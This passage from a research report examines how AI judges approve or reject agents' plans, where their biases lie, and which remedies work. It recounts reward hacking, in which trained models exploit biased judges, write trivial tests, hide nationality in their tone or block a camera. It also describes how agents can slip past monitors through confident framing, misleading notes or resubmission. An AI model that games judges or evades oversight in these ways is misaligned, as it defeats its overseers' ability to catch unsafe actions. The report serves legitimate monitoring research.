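General models do much worse here than GPT-5 did on PlanBench, although they are newer. They have to read an image and are not told which combinations of objects and actions are dangerous. The prompt may also have lowered their scores. It was the same one given to PlanGuard, which states its verdict before its reason, so the general models may have answered without tracing the steps. Bohnet and colleagues' results suggest that telling them to write out the state after each step could help, but Chen and colleagues did not test this on the general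 models.

None of these counts identifies a bias, because different causes could produce the same number of errors. GPT-5.5 missed 76 plans, possibly because it overlooked something in the image, failed to predict an interaction, treated the risk as normal in a kitchen, or judged plans safer when the planner's wording was fluent or careful.

### Whole plans and single steps

Chen and colleagues ran a smaller test of whether a judge needs to see the whole plan. They used 50 tasks, each with one safe and one unsafe plan for the same starting image. As in the server plan, every step of an unsafe plan looks safe on its own. In one condition, the judge graded each step separately against the starting image, and a plan counted as unsafe if the judge flagged any step. In the other, the judge graded the whole plan at once. The counts are again calculated from the published accuracy and F1.

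| Judge | Method | Accuracy | Unsafe plans caught, of 50 | Safe plans flagged, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard 2B | single steps | 49% | 32 | 33 |
| EMBGuard 2B | whole plan | 55% | 27 | 22 |
| PlanGuard 0.8B | single steps | 58% | 31 | 23 |
| PlanGuard 0.8B | whole plan | 60% | 39 | 29 |
| PlanGuard 2B | single steps | 56% | 30 | 24 |
| PlanGuard 2B | whole plan | 67% | 44 | 27 |

A perfect judge of single steps would flag none of these plans, so it would miss all 50 unsafe ones. When EMBGuard judged single steps, it flagged 32 of the 50 unsafe plans but also 33 of the 50 safe ones, so it was raising alarms almost at random. Seeing the whole plan raised the number of unsafe plans the larger PlanGuard caught from 30 to 44, with only 3 more false alarms.

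That judge still flagged 27 of the 50 safe plans. It may be reacting to risky objects, such as a burner and napkins in the same plan, without working out whether the order of the steps makes them dangerous. Such a judge would reject the server plan, but it might also reject the version that empties the scratch folder before moving the backup.

The test is small, so an improvement of 11 correct verdicts in 100 could be partly luck, and one of 2 in 100 means very little. GPT-5.6 Sol generated the candidate tasks and plans, so a model helped determine which plans counted as safe and unsafe, although experts screened the results. The experts also kept only challenging cases, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary plans. Chen and colleagues tested only the three small guard models this way, so the test doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 would gain from seeing the whole plan.

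### Changing the text while the plan stays safe or unsafe

None of these studies changes a plan's length, tone or stated reasons, or the order in which a judge sees two plans, while keeping the plans' safety fixed, so none directly measures any of the five biases in safety verdicts on plans. Such a test may exist elsewhere, but the error counts are not a substitute for it.

Some experiments come close to isolating bias in judging plans. Mystery Blocksworld changes the words but keeps the logic, and GPT-4's rejection rate for valid plans rose from 15.5% to 97.1%. But the new words also appear in the rules and the problem, and they remove the everyday knowledge that helps a judge follow the plan. The result is therefore better evidence of limited skill than of a preference for certain words. Khullar and colleagues kept code patches the same and changed their apparent author, but a patch is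 a single proposed change, not a sequence of steps.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to their tasks without changing what was dangerous. The planners' valid plans fell by 21.0%, and their tendency to avoid danger fell by 17.3%. Irrelevant material can therefore distract a model from danger when it writes a plan. It might also do so when the model judges one, but the experiment does not test this.

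DESPITE would be a good basis for a direct test of judges. Its tasks have reference plans that reach the goal safely and others that reach it dangerously. An experimenter could add padding, a confident opening or a false reason to the descriptions of the steps without changing the actions. The correct verdict would stay the same because the program reads only the actions.

In the example of the knife and the child, the safe plan is longer because the robot has to open a drawer, put the knife inside and close it. To control for length, the experimenter would need short and long versions of both plans, as in the length test suggested for the server plan.

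The test would also need many plans. GPT-5.5 correctly flagged 174 of the 250 unsafe plans in the MSP-Safe sample. If a false reason changed 5% of those verdicts, about 9 would change. But if repetition alone changed 6.8% of them, the rate Weng and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4-mini, about 12 would change. DESPITE has 12,279 tasks, enough to detect a 5% effect.

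## Calculations of how a bias acts over many steps and many plans

How many dangerous plans get through depends on how the judge is used, as well as on its error rate for single verdicts. A company may have its judge check every step, pick the best of many plans, or vote with other judges, and errors combine differently in each case. The four calculations below illustrate this with simple assumptions that often don't hold for real judges.

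### Checking a plan step by step

Suppose a company rejects a plan if the judge flags any of its $k$ steps. Assume that every step is safe, that the judge wrongly flags each one with the same probability $a$, and that these errors are independent. The judge passes all the steps with probability $(1-a)^k$, so the false alarm rate for the plan is

$$1-(1-a)^k.$$

If the judge flags 5% of safe steps ($a$ = 5%), it rejects 26% of safe six-step plans, 40% of safe ten-step plans and 64% of safe twenty-step plans. To reject only 5% of safe ten-step plans, it could flag only about 0.5% of safe steps. The effect of a slight bias also grows with the number of steps. If a judge biased against padding flags 7% of safe padded steps instead of 5%, it rejects 52% of safe ten-step plans in which every step is padded, up from 40%.

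The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the steps of a plan share an author, a style and a setting. A judge biased against the agent's tone might flag several steps of one plan and none of the next. Depending on how the errors are related, the false alarm rate for ten steps can be anywhere from 5%, if they always occur together, to 50%. EMBGuard, which Chen and colleagues ran step by step, flagged 176 of 250 safe plans. If errors were independent and each plan had six steps, that would mean a false alarm on about 18% of steps.

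Step-by-step checking also misses danger that arises only from a combination of steps. Each step of the server plan looks harmless in the server's initial state, so this judge would reject the plan 26% of the time, as often as a safe one. Making the judge more accurate on single steps would lower that figure. The judge could detect the danger at step 5 only if it received a prediction of what the first four steps would do to the disks.

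### Picking the best-scored plan

Now suppose the agent writes 16 plans and the company runs the one with the highest score. Assume that

$$\text{score} = \text{true safety} + \text{presentation effect} + \text{noise},$$

where the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The presentation effect is the part of the score that comes from features such as tone and length. The variances add up to 1.5, so the standard deviation of the score is about 1.22. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen plan scores about 2.16 points above average. Each part contributes to this gain in proportion to its variance:

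| Part of the score | Variance | Share of the gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True safety | 1.00 | two thirds | 1.44 |
| Presentation effect | 0.25 | one sixth | 0.36 |
| Noise | 0.25 | one sixth | 0.36 |

The chosen plan is safer than average, but by less than its score suggests. Choosing with a perfect judge would raise true safety by 1.77 points, and choosing with a judge that has the same noise but no presentation bias would raise it by 1.58.

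In this model, the judge prefers the less safe of two random plans 19.6% of the time. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) calls this probability the selection error. It reports a selection error of 20.8% for an automatic verifier that could not detect padding. As a result, the verifier preferred explanations that cited everything over precise ones.

With normal distributions, the true safety of the top-scoring plan keeps rising as the number of plans grows. But real scores may not be normally distributed. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined thousands of responses to each of several prompts and found that their reference scores departed from a normal distribution, particularly at the extremes, which matter most when someone picks the top score from a large set.

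One rare but dangerous plan with a very high score is enough to reverse the gains. If one plan in 100 is like this, a set of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates such a case exactly for a small set of possible outputs. As the number of candidates grows, the average true reward of the selected output rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10.

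Experiments have also found that selecting too hard on an imperfect grader's scores eventually leads to worse choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found this using one model as the grader and measuring quality with another that stood in for human raters. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), true reward peaked at around 512 candidates when a learned verifier made the choice, then fell to 0.10 at 2,048. When the researchers chose by executing the candidates instead, true reward rose steadily to 0.83.

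The experiment closest to plan approval is in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026). Khattar, Liu and colleagues had a robot policy propose short sequences of movements, which a physics simulator scored for safety and progress before the robot moved. They added errors to the simulator's predictions. In one test, they discarded every proposal that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the remaining one with the most progress. The number of unsafe choices still rose from 95 with 5 proposals to 161 with 75 proposals. Part of this rise may come from cases they left out when there were fewer proposals because none looked safe.

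Increasing the number of proposals from 1 to 75 lowered the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1% across all 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error. With a perfect simulator, the share fell to 4.5%. Simulator error therefore removed most of the possible benefit, and on some tasks more proposals led to more violations. When the robot had to place a banana, for example, violations rose from 4 runs in 10 with 5 proposals to 8 in 10 with 50, though Khattar and colleagues picked that task to illustrate the problem.

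### Training a planner on a judge's score

Selection can only choose among the plans that an agent already writes. Training changes what the agent writes, so presentation can account for much more of the gain. Suppose training raises true safety by $t$ and the presentation effect by $p$, and that each change gets harder as it grows. If the agent maximises

$$t + p - \frac{t^2}{2u} - \frac{p^2}{2v},$$

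it ends up with $t = u$ and $p = v$, where $u$ and $v$ measure how easy each change is. If presentation is nine times as easy to change as safety, it accounts for 90% of the gain in score, compared with one sixth of the gain under selection. Adding "undoubtedly" to a plan is certainly easier than learning to trace where a backup will be by step 5.

True safety still rises in this model because the two changes don't interfere with each other, but in practice they might. For example, an agent could raise its score by deleting "I have not checked whether anything else uses the scratch folder", which is a warning that the judge needs.

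Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, similarly describe a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. They created biased judges by adding 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise, and trained a small language model on the resulting scores. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training. Training with the ordinary judge raised its score to 47.4, while training with the judge that rewarded self-praise instead lowered it to 36.1.

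The model exploited the bonus in six of eight experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest that in the other two, the model produced the rewarded feature too rarely to discover that it paid off. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea on mathematics problems. Their judges sometimes accepted worthless answers such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". They predicted that a model would first exploit the trick with the highest exposure, where

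$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the model tries it} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}.$$

This prediction was right in all 12 main training runs in which the model exploited the judge. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them. In a separate test with two tricks, the judge accepted one 61% of the time and the other 90%. The model exploited the trick with the 61% acceptance rate because it tried that one several times as often.

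A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether models would learn to exploit that judge. On hard problems, models exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited another with 93.3% accuracy in only one. No model exploited a judge on easy problems. Lyu and colleagues' training method compares eight answers to the same problem, so it favors an accepted trick most strongly when the honest attempts fail. If planners learn in the same way, they are most likely to pick up tricks on tasks where they rarely find a safe plan.

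Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks in the model's earlier training data. Without this, the model rarely used them and did not exploit any judge within 300 training steps. Training on a judge's score can also work as intended, as it did for two of the three agents that Agarwal and colleagues trained to act safely.

### Training on approval of proposed actions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train agents on an overseer's opinion of each action instead of its results. They work at Google DeepMind, and the name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows, so an agent can learn an early action whose only use is to deceive a later check. In MONA, the reward for an action is

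$$r = r^{I} + r^{A}.$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the outcome, as a judge of plans does.

They compared the two methods in three small settings:

- **Code.** The agent wrote test cases and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and its programs did badly on hidden tests. With MONA it got a lower measured reward but did better on the hidden tests.
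- **Loans.** The agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect predictor of the rewarded answer. With ordinary training, the agent hid the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it did not.
- **Boxes.** On a small grid, the agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two boxes, and MONA avoided this.

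The overseer must not know the outcome. In the loan task, when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent went back to hiding the nationality.

However, under MONA the agent still has a reason to make a single action look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer approves it makes such deception more likely. In the server example, if the overseer approves the whole plan as one action, training can still reward the misleading note about temporary files. They advise making each action as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but small enough that no single action can do unacceptable harm. Smaller actions require more verdicts, though, which by the first calculation leads to more false alarms.

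MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems because they consider the risks still limited.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the box task with a learned one. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA, where it did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have learned enough to cheat. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer.

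### When unsafe plans are rare

The third calculation concerns plans that arrive one at a time. Assume that 20 of 1,000 plans are unsafe, and that the judge catches 69.6% of unsafe plans and flags 8% of safe ones, the rates calculated earlier for GPT-5.5 on plans for robots. Then it makes

$$20 \times 0.304 \approx 6 \text{ false acceptances and } 980 \times 0.08 \approx 78 \text{ false alarms}.$$

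Of the about 92 plans that the judge flags, only 14 are unsafe. The judge is still useful, because with it about 0.7% of the plans the company runs are unsafe, down from 2%.

Claude Opus 4.6, the stricter judge on the same plans, would miss about 3 unsafe plans and raise about 239 false alarms. It would raise more than 50 extra false alarms for each extra unsafe plan it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a lost backup does compared with the loss of an employee's time.

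A bias towards leniency would be harder to notice than one towards strictness. If a confident tone lowered the judge's catch rate by 10 percentage points, 2 more unsafe plans per 1,000 would pass, and the company might not notice until one of them did damage. If padding raised the false alarm rate by 4 points, staff would have to deal with 39 more false alarms per 1,000 plans.

The calculation assumes that both rates stay the same outside the test, but they varied even within it. GPT-5.5's rates on the test's four parts would give 5 to 7 false acceptances and 52 to 129 false alarms. A company's unsafe plans may also be harder to spot than those in the test, or its safe plans may be more obviously safe.

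The rates would also change if an agent could revise and resubmit a rejected plan. If every version is unsafe and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge approves one of the first three is $1 - 0.696^3$, or 66%. Errors on similar versions will probably be correlated, which would lower this figure, but an agent that learns from each rejection how to word its plan could raise it.

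### Panels of judges

A panel should help if its members make different mistakes. Assume that three judges each miss 30% of unsafe plans and that the majority decides. The panel misses a plan when at least two judges do, so with independent errors its miss rate is

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%.$$

If the judges always err together, the miss rate is still 30%. For a case in between, suppose all three judges give the same verdict in a share $\rho$ of cases and err independently in the rest. Then $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two judges' errors, and the miss rate is $21.6\% + 8.4\% \times \rho$.

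Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With that correlation, the three judges in the example would miss about 25% of unsafe plans. Kohli also calculates how many independent judges a panel of $k$ is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

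Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. People disagree on many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings.

Other studies also find shared errors. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the correlation between judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Panels may do better on plans. When the three models that labelled Chen and colleagues' robot plans voted, they reached an F1 of 95.65% against the experts' labels, compared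 with 90 to 92% individually.

The basic calculation also assumes that every unsafe plan is equally hard to catch. If three independent judges each miss 60% of plans whose danger comes from how the steps combine, majority voting raises the miss rate for those plans to 65%. The company could instead reject a plan whenever any judge flags it. If the judges in the first example each independently flag 8% of safe plans, this rule would lower the panel's miss rate to 2.7% but raise its false alarm rate to 22%.

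A shared bias makes the judges err together. If all three accept the agent's note about temporary files, all three will approve the server plan, and so will a fourth judge with the same weakness. Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

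## Tests of remedies

Adding more judges helps little when they all share a bias, so researchers have also tried to reduce the biases themselves. Most of their tests have judges grade answers. There is some evidence from tests where judges review an agent's actions before the agent takes them, and much less from tests on whole plans.

### Swapping the order and changing the prompt

The swap test can also serve as a remedy. The judge compares two candidates in both orders, and if its choices disagree, the result counts as a tie. The 2026 *Judging the Judges* compared nine ways of running a judge and reports five in detail:

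- a plain prompt, as the baseline
- the swap, with disagreement counted as a tie
- a rubric of five criteria, each scored from 1 to 5
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
- the rubric and the reasoning combined in one prompt, run in both orders

The study measures bias with 375 controlled pairs of answers. Fifty pairs contain identical answers, 50 compare a short answer with a padded version, 100 compare the same content in Markdown (text with headings, lists and bold type) and in plain prose, 25 compare a complete answer with a truncated one, and 150 compare answers by different models. A bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with a feature minus the share against it. No judge scored above 0.04 for position bias, but identical answers are an easy test because a judge can detect that they match.

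| Judge | Markdown, plain prompt | Longer text, plain prompt | Longer text, reasoning | Longer text, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |

Formatting had the largest effect on every judge except Llama, which reacted slightly more to length. Readability doesn't seem to explain the effect of formatting. On 30 of the pairs, two people (one of them the paper's author) chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time.

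Reasoning before the verdict lowered the Markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But it also pushed most judges towards favouring longer answers, as did the combined prompt. GPT-4o's length score went from nearly neutral to +0.28, a net shift of 16 verdicts in 50.

The study also measured how often the judges agreed with human labels on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and 200 LLMBar pairs. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better, but the other has attractive features that can distract a judge. Each cell gives the MT-Bench percentage first and the LLMBar percentage second.

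| Judge | Plain | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
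| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |

Of the 20 changes on MT-Bench, three remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests: the combined prompt for Claude, the combined prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reasoning for Claude. No remedy clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o on MT-Bench. The combined prompt lowered Llama's score by 13 points on LLMBar, although it had helped Llama on MT-Bench.

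A fix tuned to one provider's judge may not suit another's because the judges have different biases. For example, an instruction to prefer shorter answers might correct Llama, but it would strengthen Claude's existing preference for them.

The swap lowered every judge's accuracy on LLMBar, mostly because every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. A judge has to be right in both orders to score, so the swap is almost certain to lower its accuracy. A tie can be correct on MT-Bench, where people declared one in 97 of the 400 comparisons. With the plain prompt, every judge except Claude declared ties in only 3 to 4% of comparisons. The swap raised those judges' rates to between 13 and 21%, closer to the human rate.

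When a judge compares two server plans in both orders and picks a different plan each time, a person can break the tie. This keeps the order of the plans from affecting whether the backup survives, but it takes staff time even when the judge's first choice was right. It does not help when the judge prefers the dangerous plan in both orders.

### Correcting for length

A statistical length correction works on many verdicts at once. It estimates how much a difference in length changes the odds of winning, then calculates how often each candidate would win if the lengths were equal. Dubois and colleagues introduced one such correction, length-controlled win rates, in 2024. *Judging the Judges* mentions this correction but does not include it in its comparison of nine methods. None of those nine reduced the preference for length in all the judges.

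The difficult part is estimating the bonus for length, because Xu and colleagues proved that ordinary comparisons cannot separate it from the quality of longer answers. Suppose a judge approves 80% of long plans and 50% of short ones. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so a correction that attributes the whole gap to length subtracts 1.39 from the log-odds of every long plan. If the judge approved the long plans because they include a check that protects the backup, the correction removes the credit for that check and creates false alarms.

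Comparing the scores of short and long versions of the same plan, with identical commands, would give a more reliable estimate of the effect of padding. The company could then subtract that effect from the score of each new plan. But a few sentences about log files may not change a score by the same amount as impressive technical detail.

### Training judges against known cues

Zhou and colleagues trained judges to resist the biases in their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They started from questions with a better and a worse answer and had GPT-4o write more wrong answers that emphasised a cue, such as a citation or a confident tone. For position and context biases, they instead changed the order of the answers or the surrounding text. They then had GPT-4o check whether the original better answer was still better, and removed the 11.9% of new cases that failed. They first trained a small judge,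 Qwen2.5-7B, on 100 examples of reasoning per bias, then used reinforcement learning on the answer pairs, with a reward for each correct choice.

They also gave the same model the same training without the biased examples, which shows how much of the improvement comes from those examples:

| Training | Correct verdicts that cues overturned | Accuracy without cues | Accuracy with cues | Agreement on JudgeBench |
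|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Without biased examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| With biased examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |

Ordinary training made the judge somewhat more robust, and training on the biased examples roughly halved the remaining errors. On four general tests of judging, including JudgeBench, the judge trained with biased examples scored modestly lower than the one trained without them, by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Adding more biased examples didn't help. With equal numbers of biased and ordinary pairs, 11.9% of verdicts were overturned, and agreement on one benchmark, RMB, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

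The judge was 5.3 points more accurate with the cues than without them, although a judge that ignored them should do about equally well in both cases. In both the training data and the test, most cues favour the worse answer, so the judge may have learned to treat a citation or a confident tone as a sign of a bad answer. Some of the gain could also come from the filter, which kept only test pairs that a stronger model still judged correctly after the cue was added. Adding each cue to both answers, as Lukassen and colleagues did, could separate these explanations.

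Zhou and colleagues did all of this on answers, not action plans. Training a judge of plans in the same way would require safe and unsafe plans that share the same cues, such as a confident tone. If only the unsafe plans sounded confident, the judge could learn to reject any plan that sounds confident. It would then accept fewer unsafe plans in the test but reject more safe ones in use.

### Combining several judgments

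Asking the same judge several times reduces random variation in its judgments. In Bohnet and colleagues' block puzzles, voting over five judgments raised the share of correct final plans by almost 4 percentage points. This is one of the few remedies tested on plans, although the judge checked the plans for validity, not safety.

A judge's full score distribution provides similar information from a single call. When a model is about to write a score, it assigns a probability to each possible number, and the usual procedure keeps only the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared this with taking the average, weighted by probability. Suppose a judge gives the server plan an 80% chance of scoring 8 out of 9 for safety and a 20% chance of scoring 2. The most likely score is 8, but the average is

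$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 2 = 6.8.$$

In tests on answers with four judges from 2024 or earlier, the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without written reasoning, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.0% to 88.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Most of this gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied in 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half a point. The average picked the better answer in 72% of those pairs, which accounts for $0.17 \times (0.72 - 0.50)$, or 3.7 of the 4 percentage points gained. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. A judge that approves or rejects a single plan has no ties to break, so using the average may help it much less.

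Cautious ways of reading the distribution seem more relevant to safety. Wang and colleagues tested one method that uses the lowest score with a meaningful probability, roughly the first percentile, and another that subtracts a measure of downside risk from the average. The first would give the server plan a 2. The second raised GPT-4o's accuracy slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4%. With a fixed approval threshold, either method would catch more unsafe plans but also flag more safe ones. Neither removes a bias, because a confident tone that raises the whole distribution also raises its average and lowest scores.

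Written reasoning narrowed the distributions, and when the judges gave scores, the average was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. This partly conflicts with *Judging the Judges*, which found gains from reasoning but used newer and mostly larger models. In Bohnet and colleagues' plan experiments, detailed instructions to trace each action helped a great deal. Tracing a backup through six steps probably requires written reasoning more than rating an essay does.

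Averaging a judge's verdicts over equivalent policy wordings applies the same idea to inconsistency caused by rewording. It is best treated as a proposal, because Weng and colleagues' flip rates measure the size of the problem, but not how much of it averaging would remove. As with a panel of judges, a majority vote over several wordings helps only if the judge rejects the unsafe plan under most of them. If it approves the plan under most wordings, the vote makes the wrong verdict more consistent. Rejecting a plan whenever any wording produces an "unsafe" verdict would catch more unsafe plans but also cause more false alarms.

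### Withholding the author's reasons

The simplest protection against rationale deference is to hide the author's reasons from the judge. The earlier experiments with trajectories give mixed evidence on whether this helps, since an agent's written reasoning can reveal its intent but can also mislead the judge.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a second model that judges a coding agent's riskier actions and approves or blocks them before they run. This judge sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. When Anthropic included both, the judge did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The company suggests that the shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the judge.

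The comparison is direct evidence about actions that have not yet run, but Anthropic gives no figures for it. Anthropic also added the explanations and the results at the same time, so the explanations may not have caused the decline. The judge given only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones. But without the user's request as evidence of what the user wanted, it made more false alarms, blocking things the user had plainly asked for.

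Withholding the agent's text also hides useful information from the judge. If an agent names a job to cancel, the judge cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. In the server example, the judge would not see the misleading note about temporary files, but it would also miss an honest remark that nobody had checked the scratch folder. The company could hide the agent's claims and have a program supply the facts about the disks and backups.

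Evaluators could ask the judge for two verdicts on a plan, one with the agent's reasons and one without. If the verdict changed from unsafe to safe when the judge saw the reasons, a person could check whether the reasons justified the change.

### Error rates of deployed judges

The same Anthropic page reports error rates for its judge, which works in two stages. The first stage quickly checks each action that needs review and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second stage is slower and uses written reasoning to recheck the actions that the first stage flagged.

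| Test set | Error | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | false alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping | false acceptances | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | false acceptances | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check can only overturn a block, so it removes false alarms and adds false acceptances. Among 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, it would prevent about 809 false alarms and let through about one more dangerous action. The 17% figure corresponds to about 9 of 52 cases, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

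In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had recognised the danger but mistaken something in the conversation for the user's consent. A judge could misread the employee's request to free some space in the same way, although the request doesn't authorise the agent to destroy a backup. Hiding the agent's reasons from the judge cannot prevent this error, because it is the user's messages that mislead the judge.

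Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Anthropic replaced one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the judge blocked 89%. Of the 116 commands the judge allowed, the testers had blocked only 6, so having them review the judge's approvals would have added little protection.

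The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A remedy that sends more safe plans to people could therefore lead them to approve more dangerous ones. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and might have taken more care with their own files. Real users reject 39% of the agent's plans and only 3% of its single actions, but many of those rejections may be unrelated to safety.

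Anthropic also had Apollo Research insert artificial attacks into coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the judge more information about the setting, such as the state of the code repository, the judge's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This supports giving the judge facts while withholding the agent's claims. But Anthropic reports no new false alarm rate, so the drop may be partly due to the judge becoming stricter.

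An outside test suggests much higher error rates when requests are vague. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers tried the product on 128 scenarios, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. It missed 81.0% of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of safe ones. These figures deserve less weight because the account is second-hand and another Claude model supplied the labels, though humans verified them.

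*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI, in which a separate agent reviews actions that cross the boundary of a coding agent's protected workspace and approves or denies them. OpenAI says the reviewer approves about 99% of these actions, but this figure doesn't measure how often it is wrong. If 1% of the actions were dangerous, a reviewer could approve 99% by blocking exactly those, or by missing all of them and blocking the same number of safe ones.

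### Rules that a program enforces

Padding, tone and stated reasons don't affect a program that checks an agent's commands against fixed rules, because the program doesn't read them. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many safety and security requirements such programs could enforce. For example, a program can check that a ticket belongs to the customer before an agent cancels it.

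| Agent's work | Enforceable requirements | All requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 | 51 |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 | 18 |
| Medical records | 34 | 57 |
| Total | 93 (74%) | 126 |

Of the 93, 88 need only simple measures, such as checking a command's arguments or asking the user to confirm. The other five require a program to track the order of actions or the flow of information. The 74% is a share of written requirements only, and it may not hold elsewhere, partly because language models wrote the medical policy.

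Fixed rules could not express requirements about how the agent should speak, bans on inventing information, set procedures for a conversation, or anything that depends on common sense. Hong and colleagues give the example of a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could enforce this rule by checking for the exact word "compensation", but it would wrongly block customers who ask for their money back in other words.

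When agents had the rules only in their prompts, they broke enforceable requirements in 20 to 78% of tasks. In the customer-service tests, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. Enforcing the rules in code eliminated a large class of violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent gets a clear error message and tries something allowed. These figures compare enforced rules with rules in a prompt, not with an LLM judge that reviews each action.

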